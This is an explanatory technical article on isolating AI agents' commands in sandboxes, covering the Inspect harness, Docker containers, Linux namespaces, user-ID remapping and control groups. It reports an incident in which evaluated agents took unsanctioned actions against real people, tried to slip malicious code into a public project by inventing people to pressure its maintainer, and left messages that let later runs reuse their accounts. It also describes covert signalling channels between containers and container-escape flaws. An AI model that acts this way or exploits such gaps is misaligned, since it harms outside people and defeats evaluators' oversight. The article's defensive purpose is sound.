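# Container isolation and separate kernels for sandboxed AI model runs

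## How a model run is put together and what a sandbox must protect

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running the commands that an AI model writes during testing or training. Evaluators need one because current models work as agents. Given a task, a model asks for a command, reads the output and asks for the next one, usually without a person approving each step. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) notes that the sandbox is often a container made with Docker, a widely used program for packaging and running software. A container is a set of restrictions that an operating system places on ordinary programs. The main alternative is a virtual machine, which gives the model's commands their own operating system. Below, "trial" means one evaluation, experiment or training episode in which a model acts in a sandbox.

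### The path of one command

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, released an open-source evaluation framework called Inspect in May 2024. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* says that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has built its own platform on Inspect, and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, replaced an in-house framework with it. Inspect's design is typical enough to serve as the example.

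An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of problems, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide includes a sample "capture the flag" task in which the model has to find hidden text on a Linux system, using a tool named `bash` to run shell commands there.

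Suppose the model needs to list the files in a directory. The harness, here Inspect, is the trusted program that calls the model, passes its commands into the sandbox and records the results. It first sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the harness reaches it over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. A team can also run a model on its own hardware, still as a program separate from the sandbox. The model replies with text that names a tool and its arguments, but the tool has not run yet.

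The harness then runs the tool's code in its own process, outside the sandbox. In the worked example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* documentation, the tool is a short Python function containing one call to `sandbox().exec()`, with the Linux command `ls` and the name of the directory. Only the command in that call runs inside the container. The container has been up since the start of the trial, running a placeholder command to keep it from exiting, and Docker now starts `ls` in it as another process. The output returns through the same call, and Inspect adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. By default, Inspect keeps only the last 10 MB of each output stream and raises no error when it cuts the rest, so a very long result can reach the model incomplete.

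The sandbox covers only the work that the harness sends into it. Configuring a container does not move tools, agents or scorers into it. If an evaluator cuts the container off from the network, a web search tool that does not use the sandbox still works, and so does any custom tool whose Python code opens a connection from the harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents the separation between harness and sandbox as a security feature, since every command starts outside the sandbox, though the institute also foresees sandboxed agents attacking the harness through what they send back.

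An "escape" happens when code in a sandbox gains control of something outside it that the sandbox should protect. Because the model itself runs outside the sandbox, an escape can give the model's commands control of, for example, the machine that ran them, but it does not release the model. The model's weights are at risk only if that machine stores them or can access the place where they are stored.

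### Kernel, container and virtual machine

A process is a running program together with its memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every process's access to the disk, the network card and other processes' memory. To open a file or send a packet, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux man-pages' *syscalls* is the reference for the full set on Linux. For example, `ls` makes system calls to open the directory, read its entries and write the names to its output. Where a call needs permission, the kernel checks whether the process has it. The kernel therefore enforces nearly all of a computer's rules, and it is also the worst part to lose control of. As the glossary of METR's *Isolation Levels* explains, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

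Linux decides many permissions by user. Root is the user with ID 0, and traditionally its processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Modern Linux divides root's authority into parts, which is important for containers because the code inside them often runs as root.

Docker's *What is a container?* defines a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation. It has its own set of files and its own view of the system's processes, network interfaces and hostname, and the operator can limit its memory and processor time. More than one process can run in the same container, as the `ls` example showed. The files come from an image, a read-only package of everything the software needs to start. Docker adds a thin writable layer on top for each container and discards it when someone deletes the container. Apart from security, evaluators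 like this because every trial from the same image begins with exactly the same files.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that boots a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, using features of the processor. Docker's own guide says virtual machines are more strongly isolated than containers, because the kernel that containers share is also what separates them, while virtual machines have a hardware boundary between them. The advantage of containers is that they have no operating system to boot, so one starts in about a second and a single machine can hold many.

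In practice, people run containers inside virtual machines. Cloud servers are usually virtual machines that run many containers each, and on macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a small Linux virtual machine. The same evaluation with the same configuration can therefore have a different boundary on a researcher's laptop than on a physical Linux server. From here on, "the host" means the machine the sandboxes run on, including its kernel.

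Four programs take part when someone types `docker run`. The command-line client, `docker`, sends a request to a background program, the daemon `dockerd`, which may be on the same machine or a remote one. According to Docker, the daemon then fetches the image if the machine lacks it, creates the container, adds the writable layer, connects a network interface and starts the program. By default, that interface lets the container reach outside networks. The daemon relies on containerd to create, start and stop containers, and containerd by default uses runc to start them. runc requests the restrictions from the kernel and then launches the process inside them.

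Once the process is running, its system calls go directly to the host's kernel, and none of the four programs inspects them. But an operator can replace runc, and Docker's *Alternative container runtimes* lists gVisor and Kata Containers among the options. With gVisor, the system calls go to a second kernel written as an ordinary program, and with Kata they go to the kernel of a small virtual machine. The image and the harness can often stay the same, so the choice of boundary is largely separate from the design of the evaluation.

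### What needs protection

The host is the first thing a sandbox must protect, because it may hold the harness, the logs, the researchers' files and the other sandboxes. Full control of the host's kernel is the extreme case, but an agent can do harm with much less access. By default, Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to any host directory. The UK AI Security Institute explains that write access to even one directory is dangerous because an agent could change the configuration file from which the harness builds later sandboxes, giving them unintended privileges.

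A sandbox must also protect other trials. Inspect creates a fresh sandbox for each sample, even when all samples share one sandbox definition, so that they don't interfere with each other. On METR's platform, Hawk, many sandboxes share a machine, and network rules stop one sample's sandbox from reaching another's.

The code should also never read the model's API key or a task's hidden answers. Anyone holding the key could run models at the evaluator's expense and outside the evaluator's logs. In Hawk, the trusted runner makes every model call, and the sandbox holds neither a key nor the address of the gateway to the models, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. If a trial needs a container with reference solutions or secret tests, METR advises giving that container no network, so that the agent's container cannot contact it.

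A sandbox must protect the outside world from the agents inside it, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute's *Incident Report* attributes none of this to a failed sandbox. The agents ran in virtual machines and did not try to break out, and the evaluators had deliberately given them internet access.

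The same incident also affected the last item on the list, the validity of the result. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used these. The later runs were then no longer independent attempts, and a success in one of them would be poor evidence of what that agent could do alone. This kind of damage can happen without a breach of any machine, and it can go unnoticed because a stolen answer may look the same to a scorer as one the agent worked out itself. The problem is more serious in training, where rewarding a stolen answer teaches the model to steal again.

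### Code that errs, code that looks for shortcuts, code that attacks

How strong a sandbox must be depends on the code it will run. Some code does damage only by mistake, such as by deleting the wrong directory, filling the disk or starting an endless loop. When the UK AI Security Institute released its sandboxing toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern at the time. Almost any working restriction helps against such code, because the code isn't designed to get around it.

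Other code looks for shortcuts around its task. The agent tries to get the flag or pass the test using whatever is within reach, such as a solution file somebody forgot to remove, a password in a configuration file, or an open network connection. It doesn't need to defeat any restrictions because it uses the places that have none. From the sandbox's point of view, the agents in the July incident belong in this category, however hostile they were to the people they contacted. Some had a misconfigured prompt that led them to conclude the challenge had no legitimate solution, but others went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

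The remaining kind of code attacks its sandbox by finding and exploiting flaws in the kernel, the container runtime or the hypervisor. Some evaluators ask models to do this to measure the ability, and the UK AI Security Institute also sees a risk that more advanced agents will do it unasked. Measures that are adequate against accidents protect much less well against these attacks. For instance, Inspect's documentation warns evaluators not to rely on a non-root user inside the container to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may become root there.

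The distinction depends on what code does at the boundary, not on the model's motives, which are hard to establish. After the July incident, the institute could not determine to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. A model can also move between categories within a single trial, beginning with a clumsy command and ending with a deliberate search for a way out, so it is sensible to plan for the most hostile code that the trial could plausibly produce.

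### The form of a guarantee

A sandbox's guarantees always depend on particular components working correctly and on nobody having granted the code the access in question. For example, code in a container cannot send data to the internet if the host's kernel correctly enforces its network restrictions and nobody has given the container a network interface to the outside or another route there.

The components that a sandbox's security guarantee depends on are called its trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry gives the US government's definition as all the protection mechanisms in a system, both hardware and software, that are responsible for enforcing a security policy. A component is "trusted" if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. A telecommunications glossary entry, ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*,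 adds that enforcement depends on whether the mechanisms are correct, whether they are themselves protected, and whether people enter the correct settings.

For an ordinary Docker container, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the host's kernel, runc, containerd, the Docker daemon and the parts of the harness that configure the sandbox. For a virtual machine that protects its host, it doesn't include the kernel inside the machine. Code that takes over that kernel completely is still confined if the hypervisor, its simulated devices and the processor are correct. This is the main security argument for separate kernels, and its strength depends on how likely the remaining components are to have flaws that an attacker can reach.

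The half of the condition about access needs as much care, and it can fail without anyone intending it to. When an evaluator supplies no configuration for the containers, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, including the line about the network. Docker then allows outbound internet access by default, so the guarantee is lost even though every component works as designed.

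A stronger boundary does not prevent access of this kind. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that an attacker does not need to gain privileges within a container if the host offers a vulnerable service over the network. The UK AI Security Institute accordingly grades isolation separately for tools, host and network. METR similarly warns its users about even the strictest settings: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does."

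## Namespaces: what a process can see

Before runc starts a container's first program, it has the kernel create a set of namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own instance of a resource that all processes on the machine would otherwise share. According to the Linux man-pages entry *namespaces(7)*, changes to the resource are visible to processes in the namespace but not to those outside it. The host name is the simplest example. A program in a container with its own namespace for host names can change its host name to `target` without changing the names of the host or the other containers.

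Linux has eight types of namespace, and every process belongs to one namespace of each type. A process starts in its parent's namespaces unless the parent creates it in new ones. Ordinary programs are therefore all in the initial namespaces, which the kernel sets up at boot. The last column of the table gives Docker's defaults on a current Linux server.

| Type | What its members have to themselves | New one for each Docker container? |
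|---|---|---|
| Mount | The list of mounted file systems, and so the directory tree | Yes |
| PID | Process numbers | Yes |
| Network | Network devices, protocol stacks, routes, ports | Yes |
| IPC | Message queues and other objects for communication between processes | Yes |
| UTS | Host name and NIS domain name (an older kind of network name) | Yes |
| Cgroup | The visible top of the control-group hierarchy, which Linux uses to limit resources | Yes, with version 2 of control groups |
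| User | User and group IDs, and the powers that go with them | No |
| Time | The clocks that count from boot | No |

Namespace types are independent, so a container can have its own process numbers and still use the host's network. The kernel has no single object that corresponds to a container, only processes that share the same namespaces.

Three system calls control which namespaces a process belongs to. `clone` can start a new process in new namespaces, `unshare` creates new ones for a process that is already running, and `setns` joins existing ones. runc needs `setns` when a harness runs a command such as `ls` in a running container, because the new process must have the same view as the container's first process.

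An evaluator can check a container's namespaces from the host. The kernel lists each process's namespaces in the directory `/proc/<number>/ns`, as entries such as `net:[4026531969]`, and two processes with the same entry share that namespace. If a container's network entry matches that of an ordinary host program, the container is on the host's network, even if its configuration file was meant to prevent this.

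Creating a namespace usually requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the broadest of the capabilities into which Linux divides root's authority. The Docker daemon has this capability because it normally runs as root. Since Linux 3.8, any process may create a user namespace without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

### Process numbers

Suppose a harness starts a container for a trial and the host gives the container's first process the number 48213. Because runc created that process in a new PID namespace, it also has the number 1. Both numbers refer to the same process, and the kernel uses the one that belongs to the caller's namespace. If the process looks up its own number, it gets 1, while an administrator who lists the host's processes sees it as 48213. When the agent runs a command, the new process might be 22 inside the container and 48260 outside. A second container on the same host has its own process 1. PID namespaces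 can nest up to 32 levels deep, and according to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process has one number in its own namespace and one in each namespace above it.

The host can see processes inside the container, but processes inside cannot see those outside. The host can stop process 48213, lower its priority or kill it. A command inside the container that tries to kill 48213 fails, because no process has that number there. The harness has no process number inside the container, so the agent cannot target it with a system call that takes one. A process also cannot move to a higher PID namespace later, because its own is fixed at creation and it can place its children only in the same namespace or a lower one.

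The first process in the namespace, process 1, becomes the parent of processes whose own parent has ended, and when it ends, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace. This is why the sandbox's placeholder command has to keep running between the agent's commands. Processes inside the container can send process 1 only the signals it has arranged to handle, so an agent cannot kill it by accident, but a kill signal from the host always works.

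Programs such as `ps` find processes by reading `/proc`, a directory of pseudo-files that the kernel generates on request. Each mounted copy of `/proc` shows the processes visible to the process that mounted it, regardless of which process reads it. If a container kept the host's copy, `ps` would list the host's processes even though the agent could not signal them. To hide them, runc mounts a new `/proc` from inside the new PID namespace.

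### Files and the switch of root

Mounting a file system attaches it to a directory, and the list of mounts determines which file a path leads to. According to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new mount namespace starts with a copy of its creator's list, so at first the new process can still find every file on the host.

Docker has already stacked the image's read-only layers and the container's writable layer into one directory. To isolate the container from the host's files, runc next calls `pivot_root`, a system call that makes this directory `/` in the new namespace and moves the old root aside. runc then unmounts the old root. After that, no path in the container leads to the host's files, except in directories the operator has deliberately mounted there. runc starts the container's program only after these steps. The container's files remain in ordinary directories in Docker's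 storage area on the host, where the host's root user can read them during or after the trial.

The copied mounts could also remain linked to the originals. On most modern Linux systems, systemd, the program that starts the system's services, marks all mounts as shared. A file system mounted under a shared mount in one namespace also appears in the linked copies in other namespaces. This is convenient when a disk is inserted, but a sandbox's mounts should not appear on the host, so runc stops them from propagating there before it switches the root.

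### Networks

According to the Linux man page *network_namespaces(7)*, a network namespace separates resources including devices, the IPv4 and IPv6 protocol stacks, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. A new namespace has only a loopback interface, through which programs inside it can reach each other. A container with its network switched off continues to have only this interface.

Docker connects a container by creating two virtual Ethernet devices. According to the Linux man-pages' *veth(4)*, these devices always come in pairs and can form a tunnel between network namespaces. Docker puts one end in the container, where programs see it as `eth0`, and leaves the other on the host, attached to a software switch. Programs in the container can't see the host's physical network card or other containers' devices. The host can count, record or filter traffic at its end of every pair.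 Two trials can both run a server on port 8080 without a conflict. Network rules, not the namespace, determine what a connected container may contact.

### Giving a container the host's own namespaces

Docker's `--pid=host` and `--network=host` options leave a container in the host's PID or network namespace. The first removes the separation between the container's processes and the host's, and the second removes the separation between their networks. People use these options for monitoring tools and for software that is awkward to run behind a virtual network.

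An agent that shares the host's PID namespace can list every process on the machine, including the harness and the programs of other trials. It can usually read their command lines, which sometimes contain passwords or keys. It can also refer to those processes in system calls, so only the kernel's permission checks protect them, and those checks are weaker when the agent runs as root. In the example above, the agent could now refer to the harness by its process ID and might be able to kill it.

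A container that shares the host's network namespace uses the host's addresses, routes and ports directly. It can therefore connect to the many programs that rely on accepting connections only from the same machine for protection. Two trials run this way can also reach each other's servers, and the host can no longer use a virtual cable to single out one container's traffic.

Host networking also exposes the host's abstract sockets, which are local connection points that programs find by name instead of by file path. A separate network namespace hides them from the container. In 2020 the containerd project fixed a flaw, CVE-2020-15257, that let root in a container on the host's network reach containerd's own control connection through such a socket, opening a way to control the host.

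### User IDs, remapping and rootless mode

The process in the example has two process numbers, but with Docker's defaults it has only one user ID. If the image runs its program as root, the process is user 0 both inside the container and on the host. Datadog's *Containers should not share the host's user namespaces*, a rule from a monitoring company's compliance checks, confirms that containers share the host's user namespace unless somebody enables user-namespace support. Docker removes most of this root user's capabilities, but the process still has the owner's permissions on any root-owned host file it can reach.

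A user namespace changes this with a table of IDs. In the example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, the host reserves 65,536 IDs for containers, starting at 231072. For container IDs from 0 to 65535, the rule is

host ID = 231072 + container ID.

Root in the container is user 231072 on the host, user 1 is 231073, and so on up to 296607. When a process in the container opens a file, the kernel translates the process's user ID to the host's numbering before it checks permissions. User 231072 is not a person's account and owns nothing on the host except the containers' storage, so the process gets only the access to other host files that any user would have. A host file whose owner has no ID in the container appears there to belong to user 65534.

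Capabilities are also relative to a user namespace. The Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)* gives the example of a process that tries to change the hostname. The kernel finds the process's UTS namespace, then the user namespace that owns it, and checks whether the process has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` there. Root in a container may therefore be able to change the container's hostname but not the host's. Some operations, such as setting the calendar time, loading code into the kernel or creating a device, affect things that no namespace covers. The kernel allows these only for processes with privileges in the initial user namespace, which a remapped root user never has.

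The mapping also strengthens the mount namespace. If a new user namespace owns the container's mount namespace, the kernel locks the inherited mounts. Root inside the container cannot unmount one to uncover a file beneath it, or make a read-only one writable. Without the mapping, the locks do not apply, and protection depends on Docker withholding `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

An operator has to switch the mapping on. Docker's setting for this, `userns-remap`, applies to all of a daemon's containers, though the daemon itself still runs as root. While the setting is on, previously downloaded images are hidden, the operator has to arrange the ownership of directories shared from the host, and remapped containers can't use the host's PID or network namespaces. The mapping protects the host from each trial. It doesn't give two trials different user IDs, because all of the daemon's containers use the same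 range of host IDs, but their other namespaces still separate them.

Rootless mode goes further by running both the daemon and the containers inside a user namespace without root privileges on the host, according to Docker's *Rootless mode*. A flaw in the daemon or in runc therefore also gives an attacker less access to the host. The mode was experimental in Docker 19.03 but has not been since version 20.10. It also needs a range of reserved IDs, and 65,536 are enough for most images, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*. Docker warns that rootless mode ignores the options that limit a container's processor time, memory and number of processes unless the host has systemd and version 2 of control groups, so evaluators should check for both before relying on the mode.

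On laptops, Docker Desktop has a hardened setting called Enhanced Container Isolation. According to Docker's *How does it work?*, this setting gives every container a user namespace. The same container's root user can therefore be unprivileged on a laptop but real root on the team's server.

### Do user namespaces make the kernel safer?

User namespaces map root inside a container to an unprivileged user outside it, such as user 231072. Some administrators turn them off, but their main benefit is to limit the damage after something else has gone wrong. If an agent finds a carelessly shared directory, or a flaw in runc that lets it open host files, its user ID on the host determines how much it can do next. An unprivileged user mostly cannot rewrite the host's configuration, as real root can.

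Linux reserved many features for root because unprivileged programs could use them to confuse set-user-ID programs, which run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. In a user namespace, no set-user-ID program can give a process more privilege than the namespace's own root user has. According to the Linux man-pages, it is therefore generally safe to let that user use these features.

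This reasoning assumes that the code behind the features is sound. An unprivileged process that creates a user namespace receives a full set of capabilities in it, which let it create other types of namespace, mount several kinds of file system, and configure network devices and firewall rules. Kernel code that once accepted such requests only from root now accepts them from any user. A memory error in that code used to matter little, since root already controlled the machine. Now it can give an ordinary program control of the kernel, and the ID table then offers no protection because the kernel enforces it.

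Errors have also occurred in the rules themselves. Until a fix in Linux 3.19, an unprivileged process could use a new user namespace to drop a group membership and gain access to files whose permissions gave that group less access than everyone else. Until Linux 5.12, released eight years after unprivileged user namespaces arrived, a root process that lacked one particular capability could get around that restriction. Both flaws have been fixed, but they show how hard it was to make root's power depend on the namespace in a kernel built on the assumption that root controls the whole system. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has by default limited unprivileged programs' ability to create user namespaces since its 24.04 release.

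For a model run, much of the conflict goes away when namespaces created by the operator are distinguished from those created by the agent. An operator who turns on remapping creates the namespace before any of the agent's code runs. Root in that container has the same capabilities as before, but they apply to fewer resources, so the agent can reach hardly any additional kernel code. The added exposure arises if the agent's code can create further user namespaces, where it would regain capabilities that Docker had taken away. Docker's default seccomp filter, a list of permitted system calls, blocks this. Remapping with that filter in place is better than the default of no remapping for almost any trial in which the agent is root.

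The choice is harder in two situations. First, rootless mode reduces the daemon's authority, but it requires the host to let an ordinary account create user namespaces, which exposes more of the kernel to that account. Second, some tasks need to create user namespaces inside the sandbox, because web browsers use them to confine pages and agents may have to build containers. A host-wide limit on the number of user namespaces doesn't solve the problem, because the kernel applies it to root too, so setting it to zero would also stop Docker from remapping user IDs.

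### What has no namespace of its own

The eight namespace types do not cover everything a kernel holds, such as the page cache, its in-memory copy of files. Mount namespaces separate file paths but not cached contents, so two containers from one image normally read the same memory when they read the same program file. This is normally harmless, because a container gets its own copy of the file in its writable layer before changing it. But the separation depends on the kernel preventing processes from altering cached data they may only read, and some kernel flaws have allowed them to alter it. Even without a flaw, a process can sometimes infer from how quickly it reads a file that another container has recently used it.

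Linux also keeps a single kernel log for the whole machine, with no separate log for each container. The log holds messages about hardware, crashes and blocked network traffic. Docker normally uses permission checks to keep containers from reading it. If an operator relaxes these checks, an agent inside a container can read the host's messages.

In the most thorough test of the gaps, *ContainerLeaks* (2017), Gao, Gu and colleagues looked for leaks of host information in `/proc` and its companion `/sys`, a directory of pseudo-files about devices and kernel subsystems. Their tool read every pseudo-file both in an unprivileged container and on the host, matched the two readings by path and compared their contents. Both readings came from the same kernel data unless the kernel had separated the resource, in which case the container got its own data. The researchers ran the test on local machines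 with Docker and with LXC, an older container system, then looked for the same leaks in five commercial cloud services that ran different customers' containers on shared kernels.

They listed 21 files and groups of files that revealed information about the host, including its memory use, processor load, loaded kernel modules, temperatures and power consumption. Customers of the commercial services could also read most of these. One provider had restricted several files, for example by showing customers only their own share of processors and memory, but partial leaks remained.

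Seventeen of the individual channels could identify the physical machine, so two containers could use them to tell that they were running on the same one. Some held a fixed identifier, such as a random string that the kernel generates at each boot. Others held running totals, such as the time since boot, that are practically unique to one machine. A few let one container leave a signal for another. For example, a process with a distinctive name in one container showed up in a file that the other could read. Even a changing number such as free memory could work, because two containers can record it every second for a minute and compare the series.

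For evaluators, signalling through shared files matters more than identification. Two trials with no network between them could in principle still exchange signals through such a file, and their results would then not be independent. *Information Leakages of Docker Containers* (2023) examined this kind of covert communication through memory statistics, which Docker containers isolate only loosely. Neither study involved AI agents, so although they show that the channels exist, they don't show that any model has used one.

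Gao and colleagues also showed that read-only information can help an attacker do damage. An attacker in a container could watch the server's power readings and add a heavy load when the neighbours were already drawing a lot of power, with the aim of tripping a circuit breaker. In an experiment on eight servers, two well-timed bursts reached 1,359 watts, while nine bursts at fixed intervals reached at most 1,280.

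The researchers traced the leaks to two causes in the source code of Linux 4.7. In some places, the code did not use a suitable namespace that already existed. For example, a file of network priorities showed every reader all of the host's network devices, because the function behind it always started from the host's network namespace instead of the reader's. In other places, such as the power readings, no suitable namespace existed.

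Only some of the reported leaks have since been fixed. Kernel maintainers quickly patched CVE-2017-5967, which had revealed processes' real IDs on the host. Gao and colleagues recommended hiding the other files as a first step. Docker's default settings now hide the files on timers and the task scheduler and, since version 24.0.7 (October 2023), the power readings. Linux 5.6 added the time namespace, which can give a container its own count of time since boot, but Docker does not create one by default. The boot identifier and the host's memory totals are still readable in an ordinary Docker container.

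The researchers considered adding more namespaces the fundamental solution, and built an experimental one for power consumption. It estimated each container's share from counts of processor events, with errors below 5 percent on the programs they tested, and slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 7 to 10 percent. Linux has not adopted it. Each added namespace takes development work and slows programs somewhat, and the researchers acknowledge that some people argue a container with everything separated would lose its advantages over a virtual machine.

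### The exact guarantee

A namespace covers one type of object and prevents a process from using names, such as process numbers, paths, ports or user IDs, to list, address or change objects of that type in other namespaces. This holds if the kernel checks the right namespace wherever it looks up a name, and if nobody has placed the process in the host's namespace or given it an outside object directly. An open host file, for example, keeps working after the process switches to a new root directory because the process no longer needs a path to use it, so runc has to close its own files on the host before the agent's code can run.

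*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for AI agents' commands that does not require namespaces. It leaves the program in the host's directory tree and has the kernel refuse access to any path outside a permitted list. On the authors' workstation, it started a command in about 6 milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 for rootless Docker, which is useful for an agent that runs many short commands. Like namespaces, this method depends on the host's kernel working correctly. Wang and Zheng list the kernel among the components they trust and exclude kernel flaws from the attacks they consider.

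Namespaces also put no limit on quantity. A process that can see nothing but itself can still use up all of the host's memory.

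## Control groups: how much a process can use

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose combined use of processor time, memory and disk traffic the kernel measures and can limit. Most current Linux systems use cgroup version 2. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, describes the groups as a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in its parent's group. Docker makes one group for each container, so every process an agent starts there, directly or indirectly, counts towards the same total.

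A limit on one group also covers all the groups beneath it. A lower group can have a tighter limit but not a looser one, so code that managed to create its own groups could only divide up what its container already had. The settings are files on the host, and Docker makes them read-only inside an ordinary container.

### Five controls

| File | What it sets | What happens at the limit | Docker option |
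|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time in each period | The kernel pauses the group until the next period | `--cpus` |
| `cpu.weight` | Share of processor time when groups compete | Nothing: it is a share, not a ceiling | `--cpu-shares` |
| `memory.max` | Bytes of memory | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process in the group | `--memory` |
| `pids.max` | Number of processes and threads | Requests to create another one fail | `--pids-limit` |
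| `io.max` | Bytes and operations per second on each disk | The kernel delays reads and writes | `--device-write-bps` and similar |

In the kernel, all of these except the weight start at `max`, which means no limit. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container can by default use as much of a resource as the host's kernel allows. If an evaluator sets no limits, the sandbox can therefore slow down or exhaust the whole machine.

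`cpu.max` holds two numbers, a quota and a period, in microseconds. A limit of two cores is `200000 100000`, or 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds of real time. A program with eight busy threads on eight free cores uses up the quota in 25 milliseconds and then waits for the other 75. It runs more slowly but gets no error message.

Memory limits are harsher, because the kernel can't make a process wait for memory that won't be freed. When a group reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim some memory, for example by dropping cached file contents. If that fails, the kernel's out-of-memory killer kills a process in the group, never one outside it. By default it doesn't kill the whole group, so an agent's test run can be killed while its shell keeps running. If it kills the container's process 1, the container stops. A softer setting, `memory.high`, slows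 a group down and reclaims memory aggressively without killing anything.

A Docker container with an 8 GiB memory limit and no separate swap setting can also use 8 GiB of swap space, which is disk used as slow extra memory, if the host has it.

Programs in a container often don't detect these limits. The usual command for counting processors still reports all of the host's cores under a `cpu.max` limit, and the standard memory file shows the host's total memory. On a 64-core host, an agent that starts one compiler process per reported core may therefore start 64 processes in a sandbox limited to two cores' worth of CPU time, and run out of memory.

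A process limit exists because a program can exhaust the host's supply of process numbers while using little memory. Suppose a faulty script does nothing but start copies of itself, and every copy does the same. After twenty doublings there are more than a million processes. With `pids.max` at 512, the script reaches the limit after nine doublings, and every further attempt to create a process in that container fails. Other containers can still create processes. The 512 copies keep running and attempting to create more, so they use processor time up to the `cpu.max` limit, and the agent's next command in that container will probably fail too. An operator can end them all from the host by writing to the group's `cgroup.kill` file, which also kills any processes created during the operation.

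### Forty sandboxes on one host

A host with 64 cores and 256 GiB of memory might run 40 sandboxes, each with a limit of 2 cores and 8 GiB. The limits add up to 80 cores and 320 GiB, which is more than the host has. The kernel allows this because a limit caps what a sandbox can use but doesn't reserve anything for it.

For processor time the consequences are mild. Up to 32 busy sandboxes can have their full two cores each. If all 40 are busy and have equal weights, each gets

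64 / 40 = 1.6 cores.

If the operator doubles one sandbox's weight, its share would rise above two cores, but `cpu.max` limits it to two, so the other 39 get about 1.59 each. When some sandboxes go idle, the rest speed up again.

The host can run out of memory even when every sandbox is below its limit. Forty sandboxes using 7 GiB each, for example, need 280 GiB, which is more than the host has. The kernel then picks a process to kill from the whole machine, and Docker warns that it can be any process, including Docker itself. Docker makes its own daemon less likely to be killed, but a harness running on the same host has no such protection unless somebody sets it up. A memory shortage caused by a few trials could therefore kill the harness and end every trial.

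One remedy is to run fewer sandboxes. Thirty can use at most 240 GiB, excluding swap, leaving 16 GiB for the host. Another remedy is to put all 40 under one parent group with a limit of 240 GiB. If their combined use reaches that limit, the kernel chooses a process to kill only from the sandboxes, so the harness survives. The kernel usually kills the largest process, so a trial can still lose a process when another trial's request caused the shortage.

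The likelihood of such a shortage depends on how agents use memory, which Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured in *AgentCgroup*. They ran a coding agent on 144 software tasks, with two different models, in containers without limits, and recorded processor and memory use every second. Average processor use was at most 13 percent of one core. Memory use stayed near 185 MB for most of a run but jumped for a second or two when the agent ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme task, it peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Peak memory use ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks.

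A single memory limit fits this pattern badly. If the operator sets it at the peak and reserves that much for each sandbox, more than 90 percent of the memory sits unused. If the operator sets it near the average, the kernel kills the agent's tests. Some overcommitment makes sense, since 40 short bursts will rarely coincide. They are more likely to coincide when evaluators start 40 copies of one task at the same moment, as they often do.

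Zheng and colleagues propose a separate control group for each tool call, so that a test run could have a different limit from a file listing. Their prototype cut the slowest response times of high-priority work by 29 percent when memory was scarce. In their setup the agent program ran inside the container, so a kill could destroy the whole conversation. Inspect keeps the conversation in the harness, so a kill inside the sandbox does less damage.

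### Work that no group pays for

A control group limits only the resources the kernel charges to it. For memory, the kernel tracks programs' memory, cached files, several kernel data structures and the buffers of network connections, but its documentation describes this tracking as "not completely water-tight".

The kernel counts shared memory toward only one control group. If several containers use the same cached program file, for example, its memory counts toward the group that first loaded it. Two identical trials can therefore show different memory use depending on which started first. The kernel is also likely to attribute much of the disk traffic to the wrong group when several groups write to one file at once. On file systems without the necessary support, it attributes delayed writes to the root of the control group tree, where no container's limit applies.

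Control groups have no controller for disk space. `io.max` limits only write speed, so a container held to 100 MB per second can still write a terabyte in under three hours. Docker can cap the size of a container's writable layer, but only with certain storage drivers and file systems, so many evaluators depend on a separate disk or on monitoring. Network bandwidth has no controller either, though the host can slow traffic at its end of the container's virtual network link.

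Control groups also don't account for use of the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. A sandbox can stay within its share of processor time and still slow its neighbours by pushing their data out of a cache that several cores share. An operator can confine each sandbox to particular cores, which separates the caches belonging to single cores but not the larger shared one. Some processors can divide the shared cache too, through a separate kernel interface. Heo adds that the processor controls measure time but not clock speed, so 1.6 cores do less work on a hot, throttled machine than on a cool one.

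The largest gap is work the kernel does on a container's behalf. In *Houdini's Escape* (2019), Gao, Gu and colleagues examined this gap on a 12-processor desktop machine and a 36-processor dedicated server at Amazon. They gave Docker containers no special privileges, limited their processor time, memory and disk traffic, and tied them to particular cores. In five case studies, they looked for ordinary activity in a container that caused work elsewhere on the system that was not counted against the container's limits.

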